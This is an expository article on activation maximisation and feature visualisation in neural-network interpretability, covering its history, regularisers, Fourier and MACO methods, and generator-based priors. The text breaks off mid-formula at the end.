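# Activation maximisation and feature visualisation in neural network interpretability

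## Background: what a unit is and what the method was meant to show

Activation maximisation is a technique for studying a trained neural network by searching for the input that makes a chosen part of it respond most strongly. For a network that works on images, the result is an image, which researchers inspect for clues to what that part detects. When they use such images to show people what a network has learned, they call it feature visualisation. Activation maximisation dates from 2009. Most work on it concerns image classifiers, programs that take in a photograph and return a label such as "Labrador retriever".

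### Units, channels and activations

An image classifier passes a picture through a series of layers. The first layer receives the red, green and blue values of every pixel, and each later layer receives the previous layer's output. A layer contains many small detectors. Each one multiplies its incoming numbers by a set of weights, adds up the products and outputs the total, or zero if the total is negative. This output is the detector's activation. A training procedure automatically adjusts the weights over many labelled photographs until the last layer usually gives the right label. Nobody specifies what a detector in the middle of the network should detect, so researchers have to find out after training.

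Vision networks of this type apply each detector at every position in the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes a layer's output as a cube of numbers, with two dimensions for position in the image and the third for the detector. Each cell is the activation of one neuron, and a slice that holds one detector's activations at all positions is a channel. Researchers mostly study channels and often call them "neurons" too. "Unit" is a convenient word for whichever part is under study.

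Many of the best-known examples come from one network, InceptionV1 (or GoogLeNet), which Szegedy, Liu and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Going deeper with convolutions*. It has 22 layers with weights and sorts images of 224 by 224 pixels into 1,000 classes. It was trained on photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark collection of over 1.2 million images according to *Summit* (2019), a paper on visualising large networks. The classes are fine-grained, with separate ones for Siberian husky and Eskimo dog. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) points out that the network has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog. Unsurprisingly, it has many units for parts of dogs.

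One of these is channel 409 of mixed4b, a layer in the middle of the network. The layer has 512 channels at 14 by 14 positions, so a single photograph produces 100,352 activations there. Photographs of dogs' heads activate channel 409 strongly, which suggests that it detects dog heads. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah (2020) noted that it might instead respond to snouts alone, or to a texture of fur that occurs only on heads. Snouts, eyes and head fur appear together in ordinary photographs, so all three explanations fit the same pictures. Olah then examined a synthetic image that activation maximisation had produced for this channel. It contained a snout, eyes and fur in roughly the arrangement of a head, and Olah concluded that "dog head" was nearly correct.

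Making such an image requires the gradient, which lists, for each pixel value, how fast the unit's activation would rise or fall if that value changed slightly. Activation maximisation uses the gradient to change the image and keeps the weights fixed, unlike training, which uses gradients to change the weights.

InceptionV1 is old, but researchers still use it, for instance in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025). *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* explains that it uses InceptionV1 because the network's neurons seem unusually meaningful, and adds that the cause was still under investigation. The network's popularity therefore has a drawback, since a method that works well on it may work less well on others.

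### A general question about the unit

Activation maximisation is meant to show what a unit responds to across all the inputs it might receive. Attribution, a different family of techniques, is used to find which parts of one particular picture mattered for the network's response. It usually produces a saliency map, a heat map laid over the picture. If the network has labelled a photograph "Labrador retriever", the map might highlight the pixels around an ear, but it would not show what kind of ear, or what besides an ear, would have the same effect in another photograph. A synthetic image for channel 409 suggests what excites the channel, but does not show whether the channel affected the label of any given photograph.

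The names were not always so distinct. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), whose methods much later work follows, mention in *Feature Visualization* that some authors had used "feature visualization" to mean attribution. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) covered both techniques in one paper, *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. The two techniques also work well together. Attribution can pick out the channels that contributed to a label, and synthetic images can then give a viewer some idea of what those channels detect.

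### From brain cells to optimised images

Neuroscientists had asked the same general question about brain cells decades earlier. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from single cells in the visual cortex of cats, using a loudspeaker to make the firing audible. Circular spots of light and dark had produced no response. Then, after several hours with one cell, they slid a black dot into their projecting instrument and the cell went off "like a machine gun", as Hubel is quoted in *The life of the cortical column*, a history of this research. Such cells turned out to respond to edges at a particular orientation. In *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019) present activation maximisation as the descendant of this work, with the difference that it synthesises preferred stimuli, whereas Hubel and Wiesel found them among the pictures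 they had.

The older procedure for finding what a unit responds to depends on somebody thinking of the right picture. In *XDream*, Xiao and Kreiman (2020) describe this traditional search as a combination of intuition, earlier studies and luck. With an artificial network, a researcher knows every weight and can instead compute how to change a picture to increase the unit's activation.

Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, were the first to exploit this. They reasoned that a pattern to which a unit responds maximally could be a good first approximation to what the unit does. The simple way to find one is to run a dataset through the network and keep the images with the highest activation. But how many should one keep, and how should one combine them? Perhaps only a part of each image matters, and inspection does not easily reveal which.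 They then observed that nothing obliged them to stay within the dataset, and restated the task as an optimisation problem:

x* = arg max h(θ, x), over all x with ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is the image, θ stands for the network's fixed weights and h is the activation of the chosen unit. The condition fixes the overall magnitude of the image, ‖x‖, at ρ. Without it, the problem may have no solution. For example, Erhan and colleagues measured activation before the final non-linear step, so for a first-layer unit h is w·x + b, a weighted sum of pixels plus a constant, and increasing the contrast of a suitable image would raise h without limit. With the condition, the best image is x* = ρw/‖w‖, which is the unit's weights, rescaled. Researchers already viewed first-layer weights as pictures. The new formula gave the same pictures for that layer and also applied to deeper layers, whose weights do not correspond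 to pixels.

The first tests used small networks and small images, either handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels or patches of natural scenes of 12 by 12 pixels. For each unit, the search was run from nine images of random noise. Most of the nine searches ended in roughly the same pattern, which surprised Erhan and colleagues, since a function this complicated could easily have had many peaks. They also fed each unit's pattern to the other units in its layer and found that it mostly activated its own unit. Some third-layer units in the digit networks yielded shapes resembling digits, and some units trained on natural patches yielded corners.

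When they enlarged the patches to 20 by 20 pixels, however, the search no longer settled on one pattern per unit. They suspected that it had worked earlier because the data were simple. This cast some doubt from the start on the hope that one image could characterise a unit, even with images far smaller than photographs.

Neuroscientists have since brought the method back to the study of the brain. Xiao and Kreiman evaluated a system that uses an image-generating network and a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradient, to create images that strongly activate neurons in the macaque visual cortex during recording. Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, fitted a model that predicts human brain-scan responses from the activations of a later Inception network, then optimised images for five brain regions.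 In each of two people scanned, four of the five regions responded more to the images optimised for them than to the others, though the difference was statistically significant in only three regions for one person and one for the other. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal Tuning Aligns Dynamically with Object- and Texture Manifolds*, used the responses of neurons in three visual areas to guide image synthesis. One motive was that pictures chosen by people can mislead. A single neuron may respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge, and Wang told the Harvard Gazette (2026) that a label like "cat neuron" can be useful but "can also be a trap".

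### What its developers expected

The obvious alternative to a synthetic image is a natural example, a real dataset image that strongly activates the unit and is easy to find. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) showed the top nine for each channel, including a channel for dog faces, so that viewers could see how much the image can vary while the response stays high. This raises the question of why anyone would optimise an image instead.

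According to the 2017 article, optimisation helps to show what a model is "really looking for", because it separates the things that cause a response from those that merely accompany the causes. "Looking for" is a figure of speech, since the unit only computes a number. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit activated by a picture of a bird on a branch. The picture alone does not show whether the unit responded to the bird or the branch. Olah and colleagues argue that a synthetic image establishes a causal link, because everything in it is there because it made the unit fire more.

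The argument is right that the snout and eyes in the image for channel 409 raise its activation, provided that they come from the network under study and not from a second model used to make the picture realistic. But other features might also raise it, and snouts and eyes may not be what activates the channel in most of the photographs it responds to.

The developers also hoped to find informative images outside the dataset, since a dataset holds only a small fraction of possible images and may not include the most informative one for a given unit. Nguyen and colleagues give an example from a captioning network, where the target was a whole sentence rather than a single unit. When they synthesised images to make the network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", the images showed branches and trees but no bird, which suggested that branches alone could prompt the caption. To test this,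 they erased the bird from a real photograph with an image editor, and the network's caption still mentioned a bird. A search through ordinary photographs could easily have missed this fault, because birds and branches so often appear together in them.

Natural examples show variety, and they need not all come from the top of a unit's activation range. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) describes sampling them at random from ten equal bands between zero and the highest activation on record, because the top few can give a false impression of a unit. Synthetic images can also mislead, although the one for channel 409 narrowed down what the photographs left open. For channel 143 of the layer mixed4a, Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert first obtained a picture with two eyes and downward curves, which looks like the top of a dog's head. When they generated several different images,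 some had no eyes, and the common element seemed to be fur. Natural examples were broadly consistent with this, and included a spoon whose colour and texture happened to resemble dog fur.

The 2017 article concludes that feature visualisation by itself "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding", and treats it as one building block among other tools. Four months later, in its announcement of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, Google Research wrote that the earlier work had left out how the neurons connect to what the network does in practice.

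How much these limits matter depends on what the images are for. The most modest aim is to suggest hypotheses. An image that prompts the guess "dog head" is useful if the guess is worth testing, and a wrong guess wastes only the time it takes to refute it.

Explaining mechanisms is a more demanding goal. Olah wanted to reverse-engineer the network by reading its weights like a computer program, and believed that the weights make sense only to someone who already understands the neurons they connect. He used synthetic images as "variable names" for the neurons, which are easier to remember than a label like 4b:409. If a name is wrong, the reader may misinterpret every connection to or from that unit.

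A third aim is to let people predict behaviour, preferably at a glance. The 2017 article argued that varied synthetic images could show what activates a neuron precisely enough for viewers to make predictions and check them against real pictures. But as Erhan and colleagues noted in 2009, activation maximisation produces features and leaves people to decide which examples fit them. Someone who sees the image for channel 409 must still judge whether a fox, a teddy bear or a dog seen from behind would activate it, and a handful of real photographs might help that person just as much. Experiments can settle which works better for prediction, but the results may not match how well the method has suggested hypotheses or explained mechanisms.

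## Optimising an image for one unit

### The objective and the loop

Erhan and colleagues kept their search within bounds by fixing the overall magnitude of the image. Most later work subtracts a penalty from the activation instead:

x* = arg max [f(x) − λR(x)]

Here f(x) is the activation under study, and R(x) is the regulariser, a penalty that grows as the image x departs from what the researcher considers a readable picture. The weight λ sets how much the penalty counts. If λ is zero, only the activation matters, but if λ is very large, the penalty dominates and the result may be a blank image.

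No formula solves this for a deep network, so researchers climb towards a maximum in small steps. They usually start from random noise and run it through the network to obtain the activation. Backpropagation, the procedure that also supplies gradients during training, then works back through the layers to find the gradient for every pixel. They add a small multiple of this gradient to the image, subtract the corresponding term for the penalty, and repeat:

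x ← x + η(∂f/∂x − λ ∂R/∂x)

The step size is η. The loop ends after a set number of steps or once the activation reaches a chosen level. In *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues replaced the penalty term with an operation on the whole image after each step, such as a slight blur. This is more flexible because some useful operations, such as setting faint pixels to zero, are not the gradient of any penalty.

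A unit with two input pixels illustrates the procedure. Let its weights be w = (3, 4), so that f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂, and let the image have a length, √(x₁² + x₂²), of at most 1. The starting image (1, 0) gives an activation of 3. The gradient of a weighted sum is its weights, so a step of size 0.1 adds (0.3, 0.4) and produces (1.3, 0.4). This image's length is 1.36, which exceeds the limit, so both pixels are divided by 1.36. The result is about (0.956, 0.294), with an activation of about 4.04. Two more steps raise the activation to 4.56 and then 4.80. The optimum is (0.6, 0.8), with an activation of 5. This is the weight vector divided by its length, which matches the 2009 formula for a first-layer unit.

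A penalty can produce the same image as a limit on length. If R(x) is x₁² + x₂² and there is no limit on length, the best image is w/(2λ), which is (0.6, 0.8) when λ is 2.5. Doubling λ gives (0.3, 0.4), the same pattern at half the contrast.

The gradient in this example never changes, so the search always moves in the right direction. In a deep network, changing the pixels switches other units on and off, which changes the gradient. The search therefore has to recompute the gradient at every step, and it may end on a peak that is not the highest.

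### Which number to maximise

For a channel, f can be the activation of the neuron at one position or the average activation over all positions. A single neuron receives input from only part of the image, so the optimisation changes only that part. Maximising the channel average tends to fill the image with repetitions of a pattern. Most images in *Feature Visualization* use the channel average.

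Researchers can also target a whole class. The last layer of a classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of class c is exp(S_c) divided by the sum of exp(S) over all the classes. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score with a penalty on the squared magnitude of the image:

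arg max [S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²]

They started with an image of zeros. They had trained their network on photographs with the average training image subtracted, so zero represented that average, and they added the average back to the finished image.

Simonyan and colleagues chose the raw score because the probability of a class can rise without any change in the evidence for it. Suppose two classes both have a score of 2, so each has a probability of 0.5. Lowering the second class's score to −3 raises the first class's probability to 0.993, although its own score is still 2. An image optimised for probability might therefore show mainly what lowers the other classes' scores. Simonyan and colleagues also tried optimising the probability and got less distinct images. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert also got better results with raw scores, but in *Feature Visualization* they give another possible reason,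 which is that softmax may simply be hard to optimise through. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025) use the raw score in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* and repeat Simonyan and colleagues' 2013 explanation.

In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues point out that an image optimised for the raw "hartebeest" score is likely to raise the "impala" score as well, because the two antelopes look alike, and the impala score may even end up higher. Such an image does not show what is distinctive about the hartebeest unit. To show that, they recommend maximising the softmax value or its logarithm.

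DeepDream, which made this technique famous in 2015 with its hallucinatory pictures, maximises the sum of the squared activations across an entire layer. The gradient of a² is 2a times the gradient of a, so activations that are already strong have the most influence on the next step. When applied to a photograph, the optimisation therefore amplifies whatever the layer already detects, and a patch of cloud that weakly excites some dog-head channels can turn into dogs' heads. The result shows broadly what the layer detects, but not which unit contributed what.

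### Why the unconstrained result looks like noise

Without a regulariser, the loop raises the activation, but the image usually looks like coloured static. The 2019 survey by Nguyen and colleagues includes an image optimised for the "bell pepper" output of an early ImageNet classifier, which the network labels a bell pepper but a person sees only as a fine-grained pattern.

The number of inputs explains much of this. InceptionV1 receives 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. Suppose a unit is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights whose average size, ignoring sign, is 0.01. Raising every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowering every input that has a negative weight by the same amount would add 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15, to the activation. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.01 is less than three of the 256 levels in an ordinary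 digital image, which is hard to see. Random shifts of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically changing the activation by only about 0.04 if every weight had a size of exactly 0.01. The effective pattern follows the signs of the weights, which need not form a picture.

An adversarial example is a natural input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a model give a wrong answer. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argue that many small changes to a unit's inputs can add up to a large change in its activation. If a unit has n inputs and an average weight size of m, shifting each input by ε in the direction that raises the activation increases it by εmn. They changed InceptionV1's label for a photograph by shifting each input by 0.007. They also tested a model consisting only of a weighted sum followed by a squashing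 function, trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% after a shift of 0.25 per pixel, and the pattern of shifts did not look like a 3 or a 7.

Networks are not weighted sums, however, and the linear account is probably incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) measured how often a network's response changes slope as the input moves away from a photograph, and found more changes along the adversarial direction than along random ones. The linear account assumes hardly any. The arithmetic still shows that a great many tiny contributions can produce a large activation.

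Yosinski and colleagues tentatively suggested that the patterns are so fine because of the first layer, where the five edge detectors for the broadest patterns had an average activation of 90 and the five for the finest patterns only 5.4. A second-layer unit that combines both kinds would need larger weights on the weaker detectors. The same weights multiply the gradient on its way back to the pixels, which would exaggerate fine detail. *Feature Visualization* points instead to operations that shrink the image between layers by skipping positions or pooling neighbours, because these leave a checkerboard pattern in the gradient, but it adds that the cause is not fully understood.

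*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2014) showed that classifiers can label images with high confidence even when people can't recognise anything in them. The paper mostly used evolutionary algorithms, which mutate a population of images and keep the best. For a network that reads handwritten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced static that it classified as a particular digit with at least 99.99% confidence. An ImageNet classifier was harder to fool. When each pixel mutated separately, median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although 45 of the 1,000 classes had an image above 99%. With an encoding that favours symmetry and repetition, the median reached 88.11% after 5,000 generations. Gradient ascent, starting from the average ImageNet picture plus slight noise, also produced mostly unrecognisable images that reached 99.99% confidence.

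Nguyen and colleagues' main explanation for their fooling images is that a classifier learns only the boundaries between classes. The region on the "starfish" side of every boundary may be far larger than the part that contains photographs of starfish, and training does not penalise high confidence in the rest of it. Some of the fooling images still contained recognisable features of their class. The one for "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the one for "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of water. People could often see the connection once they knew the label. Even an image that looks wrong can therefore contain real information about the classifier, and a regulariser is meant to make more of that information visible.

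### Penalties on brightness and detail

Simonyan and colleagues used an L2 penalty, the sum of the squared pixel values, which keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating the image. The resulting pictures are ghostly, but dog faces and fox ears are discernible in them, often repeated several times. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the procedure with some changes, the images were still mostly unrecognisable, even though the network's confidence in them could reach 99.99%.

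An L2 penalty cannot remove static, because it doesn't depend on how the pixels are arranged. A row of four pixels with the values 0, 0, 1, 1 is an edge, and one with 0, 1, 0, 1 is a fine stripe, but both have a sum of squares of 2. A total variation penalty adds up the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, which gives 1 for the edge and 3 for the stripe. *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) used this penalty to reconstruct photographs from a network's activations, and *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) applied it to activation maximisation.

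Plain total variation favours flat patches with abrupt borders. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore raised the differences to a power greater than 1, which penalises one large jump more than several small ones. With a power of 2, a sharp edge from 0 to 1 has a penalty of 1, while a ramp through 1/3 and 2/3 has a penalty of only 1/3. The images become smoother but lose some sharpness.

Yosinski and colleagues reduced fine detail by blurring the image, typically on every fourth step. Almost every pixel has some effect on the activation, so the search also fills the background with patterns that contribute very little. To suppress these patterns, they zeroed the pixels with the smallest values, or those with the smallest estimated effect on the unit. Each method helped by itself, but too much of it could ruin the image or stop the search from working. They tried 300 random combinations of settings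 and selected four that complemented one another. For the "gorilla" output, the four combinations give pictures in recognisably different styles, one with only sparse outlines and another with dense, soft shading.

Blurring and total variation also suppress real edges, which may matter for a unit that detects fine fur or mesh. A bilateral filter partly addresses this by smoothing an image while preserving strong edges. None of these methods does much about overall composition. Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey that an image for "bell pepper" may contain several pieces of shiny green skin and no whole pepper. The network may never have learned the shape of a pepper, or adding another piece of skin may just be the easiest way to increase the score. Researchers have tried concentrating the changes near the centre, or starting from the average of some training photographs, which makes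 the image more coherent but adds more settings to adjust.

### Moving the image and changing its coordinates

Another weakness of static is that it depends on exact alignment with the network's weights. Suppose the weights in the example with 150,528 inputs alternate in sign like a chessboard. The most effective small change is then also a chessboard, and it adds about 15. If the image moves sideways by one pixel, every raised input lines up with a negative weight, and the same pattern subtracts about 15. Its average effect over the two positions is zero. A large, smooth shape hardly changes when it moves by one pixel, so its effect stays about the same.

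Researchers exploit this by randomly shifting, rotating or scaling the image before each step. The objective becomes the average activation over these transformations. According to *Feature Visualization*, even small movements are very effective, especially when combined with some control of fine detail. At each of 2,560 steps, its recipe pads the image by 16 pixels, shifts it by up to 16 pixels, scales it by up to 5%, rotates it by up to 5 degrees, shifts it again by up to 8 pixels and crops off the padding.

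The recipe also changes the coordinates in which the search takes place. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have similar values, so altering one pixel independently of the next is a poor way of moving from one natural-looking image to another. The Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, from broad gradations (low frequencies) to fine ripples (high frequencies). Instead of adjusting pixels, the search adjusts the strengths of the waves:

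x = F⁻¹(s ⊙ z)

Here z holds the adjustable numbers, s multiplies each of them by a fixed scale, and F⁻¹ turns the waves back into pixels. Photographs have most of their energy in the low frequencies, so those get the larger scales. Under plain gradient ascent, the scale acts twice, first on the gradient and then on the change to the image. So if one wave has ten times the scale of another, its amplitude in the image changes a hundred times as much for the same image gradient. Red, green and blue also tend to rise and fall together, so the recipe uses their correlation, measured in the training photographs, to separate them.

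The new coordinates keep every image available and do not change which images have the highest activation, so strictly speaking they are not a penalty. They change the route the search takes, and therefore the peak it is likely to reach. The resulting pictures looked better and developed faster. It remained unclear whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also act as a regulariser. Ordinary gradient ascent kept improving when it had exponentially more steps, which suggests that the coordinates only add speed. But the new coordinates reduced fine patterns even with all other regularisers turned off, which suggests that they also regularise.

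### Changing the network instead of the search

All these remedies treat the noise as something for the search to avoid. Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, treated it as a property of the network. They used adversarial training, which prepares a network for the worst small change to each photograph. The inner part of the procedure finds the change δ, of length at most ε, that increases the training error most. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to reduce the error on the altered photograph:

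min over θ of the average of [max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of error(θ, x + δ, y)]

Engstrom and colleagues trained ordinary and robust versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, and maximised the activation of individual units in the layer before the output, without a regulariser. For the ordinary network, the activation rose, but the image often still resembled its starting point or contained patterns that were hard to identify. The robust network produced recognisable features. A unit's images showed the same concept whether the search started from noise or from various photographs, and that concept also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

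This is good evidence that gradient ascent does not inevitably produce static. It is less useful for understanding an ordinary network, because the robust one has different weights and has learned different features. Robust training also tends to reduce accuracy somewhat. Engstrom and colleagues warn that regularising the images from an ordinary network, which is the usual approach, may hide features that the network uses.

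### Fixing the magnitudes

The recipe in *Feature Visualization* was developed on InceptionV1 and works less well on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) applied it to a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and repeatedly combines information from all of them. They made images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and averaged the strength of each spatial frequency across the images. The images had far more energy in the high frequencies than photographs do. Adding more transformations did not remove this excess, which they did not see in older networks.

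Their method, MACO, separates two properties of each wave. Its magnitude is how strong it is, and its phase is where its crests fall. People recognise objects mainly by phase, because phase determines where the waves line up to form edges. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over ImageNet photographs and lets the search change only the phases:

φ* = arg max over φ of the average of f(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^{iφ})))

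In this formula, r holds the fixed magnitudes, φ the phases, and τ a random transformation. Fine ripples can no longer build up because the magnitudes fix their total strength in advance. There is no penalty weight to tune, and the only remaining transformations are added noise and random crops that cover a quarter of the image on average. The search takes 256 steps.

Fel and colleagues then tested the images on six other classifiers. These assigned between 64% and 96% of the MACO images for one vision transformer, FlexiViT, to the intended class, compared with 25% to 61% for the 2017 recipe. MACO also did better than the older recipe in a test of whether the images helped people predict what a network responds to.

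They also removed parts of each method to see what those parts contributed. The table gives the class score in FlexiViT and the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which measures how far a set of images is from real photographs of the same classes. A lower FID means more realistic images.

| Method | Class score | FID |
|---|---|---|
| MACO | 5.12 | 211.0 |
| MACO without crops | 8.18 | 299.2 |
| MACO without crops or noise | 11.7 | 324.5 |
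| 2017 Fourier recipe | 3.22 | 259.0 |
| 2017 Fourier recipe without transformations | 12.4 | 312.5 |

The two reduced versions of MACO also lack the transparency mask, which fades out unimportant areas, but the mask made little difference to either measure. Within each method, the less realistic images have higher activation. Making an image readable therefore lowers activation, by more than half in these results. MACO still beats the full 2017 recipe on both measures.

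Fel and colleagues acknowledge that these measures are biased towards images that resemble photographs. A network may rely on something that photographs of the class seldom show clearly. An image that exposed this might have to depart from the natural magnitudes, and would then be rated less realistic.

### What researchers use now

Recent papers still use the older remedies, usually several at once. *SALVE* (2025) combines an L2 penalty, total variation and random transformations. *Probing the Probes* (2025) uses the default rotations, scalings and crops of a public implementation of the 2017 method. It targets a concept such as "car" or "horse", represented by a direction in a layer. *Towards Distributed Neural Architectures* (2025) uses Fourier coordinates and separated colours, and adds pixel noise that fades over 2,048 steps.

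Zhu and Cangelosi applied the same Fourier procedure, with 1,000 steps and random transformations, to three convolutional networks and a vision transformer. All four produced red and black spots for "ladybug". The transformer's images were more diffuse, without clear boundaries between objects, which suggests that newer architectures are still difficult to visualise.

Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, use MACO to generate images, from which they derive written explanations of a classifier's decisions. For each photograph, they optimised an image for the neurons that had contributed most to the classifier's label, then checked whether the classifier gave the new image the same label. The labels matched in 92% of cases for a ResNet-50 but only 11% for a vision transformer. MACO worked well for the transformer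 only after they changed the target from neurons to features from a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. The labels then matched in 99% of cases.

*Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applies the same tools beyond classifiers, to an image generator that works on a compressed code instead of pixels. It applies random shifts, rotations and scalings to the code, along with a total variation penalty, and needs two further penalties to keep the code within the range that the generator can decode. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reverses the usual aim by searching for an image that reduces the input of the network's last layer to zero. This image is meant to serve as a neutral point of comparison for attribution methods.

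### Local maxima and restarts

A deep network's activation, as a function of the image, has many peaks. Gradient ascent climbs whichever peak it starts on and stops at a local maximum, where every small change would lower the objective. A much higher peak may exist elsewhere, so the usual precaution is to run the search several times from different random images. This does not guarantee finding the highest peak, even if the runs agree. Nguyen and colleagues report in their survey that different starting images often lead to similar results, even for units that respond to several kinds of thing.

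A recent study gives a reason for caution about choosing the image with the highest activation when runs disagree. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, studied a model from Meta that predicts brain-scan responses to video, sound and text. They optimised still images for seven regions of the visual cortex, with five restarts of 3,000 steps for each region. They maximised the predicted response of the target region minus the average response of the rest of the cortex, with a mild penalty on the total energy of the waves. They subtracted the average because images optimised for one region alone tended to excite many others.

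One target was the fusiform face area, a brain region that responds more to faces than to other objects. All five restarts produced some facial features, but the clearest face, with a distinct eye, brow, nose and mouth, did not have the highest predicted activation. Bladon and Bent conclude that activation is a weak guide to how interpretable an image is, and recommend inspecting several restarts to choose representative images.

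The evidence for this is thin, consisting of two researchers' impressions of a few images for one region. They had also replaced one of the original five images in the grid of results with the clearest face their method ever produced. But their other measurements also suggest that a very high activation doesn't necessarily mean a better face. The best optimised image had a predicted response of 0.339, about four times the 0.080 for a photograph of a real face, although they tried only one photograph. When they allowed colour, the response was almost the same, 0.343, but the image had a pink and teal tint and a layer of fine texture over the face. Working in greyscale at low resolution removed the texture and barely reduced the activation.

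A researcher who expects the region to respond to faces and chooses between restarts by eye will probably pick the image that looks most like a face, so that image is not independent evidence for the expectation. Showing the image and activation from every restart lets readers judge for themselves.

### How much comes from the regulariser

These images became readable only after researchers intervened to make them so. *I know it when I see it* (2017) argues on these grounds that the intuitive appeal of feature visualisation depends on regularisation. Without regularisation, the optimised image means nothing to a person, and the regulariser makes it resemble a natural image.

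However, a hand-set regulariser can supply only a limited part of the image's content. Total variation depends on differences between neighbouring pixels, and MACO's magnitudes measure how much fine and coarse detail an average photograph contains. Neither includes the shape of a snout or an eye, so if one appears in an image that started from noise, its shape must have come from the network's weights.

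An experiment in *Feature Accentuation* (2024) supports this. The method starts with a photograph and exaggerates whatever excites a chosen unit, while a penalty keeps the result close to the original. With a trained network, a photograph of a junco, a small songbird, came to look more like whichever bird class was the target. The experimenters then replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top. The changes no longer resembled the target birds, and as more layers became random, the penalty dominated and the photograph stopped changing, so the penalty evidently did not supply the birds' features. The test is less informative about searches that begin with noise, because this one started from a realistic picture.

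A regulariser influences which of the many strongly activating images the search finds. A unit may respond to fine stripes even if the image contains none, since the regulariser may have removed them. Colours, contrast, the amount of empty background and the sharpness of edges are also poor evidence about the unit, as the different styles of gorilla show.

Researchers can introduce a subtler bias when they choose the settings. Yosinski and colleagues selected their four combinations by looking at the images. Bladon and Bent set their penalty at the lowest value that visibly suppressed fine textures. These are sensible ways to get clear pictures, but they favour settings under which the network appears to detect things that people can name. If a unit depended on a texture that people cannot interpret, the same procedure would tend to remove that texture from the image. Repeating the search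 under several regularisers partly guards against this, since a feature that appears under all of them is less likely to be caused by any one. The problem is greater with a prior learned from photographs, which can supply a whole face by itself.

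## Generative models and real activations as guides to realistic images

Since 2016, researchers have used image priors learned from photographs. Some methods search among the outputs of an image generator, and others match the activations that real photographs produce. The images are much easier to recognise than those made with hand-set regularisers such as MACO's, but it is harder to tell which details are needed to activate the unit.

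### Searching a generator's codes

An image generator is a network that turns a list of numbers, its code, into a picture. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, optimised the code instead of the pixels:

z* = arg max [f(G(z)) − λ‖z‖]

G is the generator, z is its code, and f is the activation under study. The generator's weights stay fixed too, and backpropagation continues past the pixels and through the generator to the code. The search can reach only images that the generator can produce, which rules out most static.

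The generator had learned to reverse part of CaffeNet, an image classifier. One of CaffeNet's late layers reduces a photograph to 4,096 numbers, from which the generator had to rebuild it. Training favoured outputs that resembled the original in their pixels and in the activations they produced, and that a second network could not distinguish from real photographs. Generators that reversed earlier layers produced repeated fragments. Nguyen and colleagues suspected this happened because each number in an early layer describes only a small area of the image, so no single number determines whether the picture shows one robin or four.

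They also kept each number in the code within a range typical of real photographs, which improved the images substantially. They chose the remaining settings by judging how the resulting images looked, and found no correlation between a unit's activation and how recognisable its image was.

The same generator worked well for a scene classifier with almost the same design. Image quality was lower for InceptionV1 and lower still for ResNet-50. A poor image may therefore result from a mismatch between the generator and the network, or from the difficulty of passing gradients through many layers, rather than from the unit detecting something obscure.

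A generator keeps an image coherent by changing many pixels together, and this can add things the unit does not respond to. Suppose one number in the code controls the size of both a bird's beak and its wings, and the unit responds only to the beak. The search will increase that number because a larger beak raises the activation, and the wings will grow too. A search over pixels would not have changed the wings.

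The image for "lawn mower", for example, contains grass, which Nguyen and colleagues take as evidence that the unit responds to grass. But the generator was trained on photographs, in which lawn mowers usually stand on grass, so it might have added the grass even if the unit does not respond to it.

### Balancing realism and activation

The images for a given unit also tended to look alike. For the "cardoon" class, a thistle-like plant, nearly all were close-ups of a single plant on a green background. In a follow-up, Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, replaced the search for one best image with sampling from a probability distribution:

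p(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)

The factor p(x) is high for images that resemble real ones, and p(c | x) is the classifier's probability for class c. Taking the gradient of the logarithm and adding noise gives the update:

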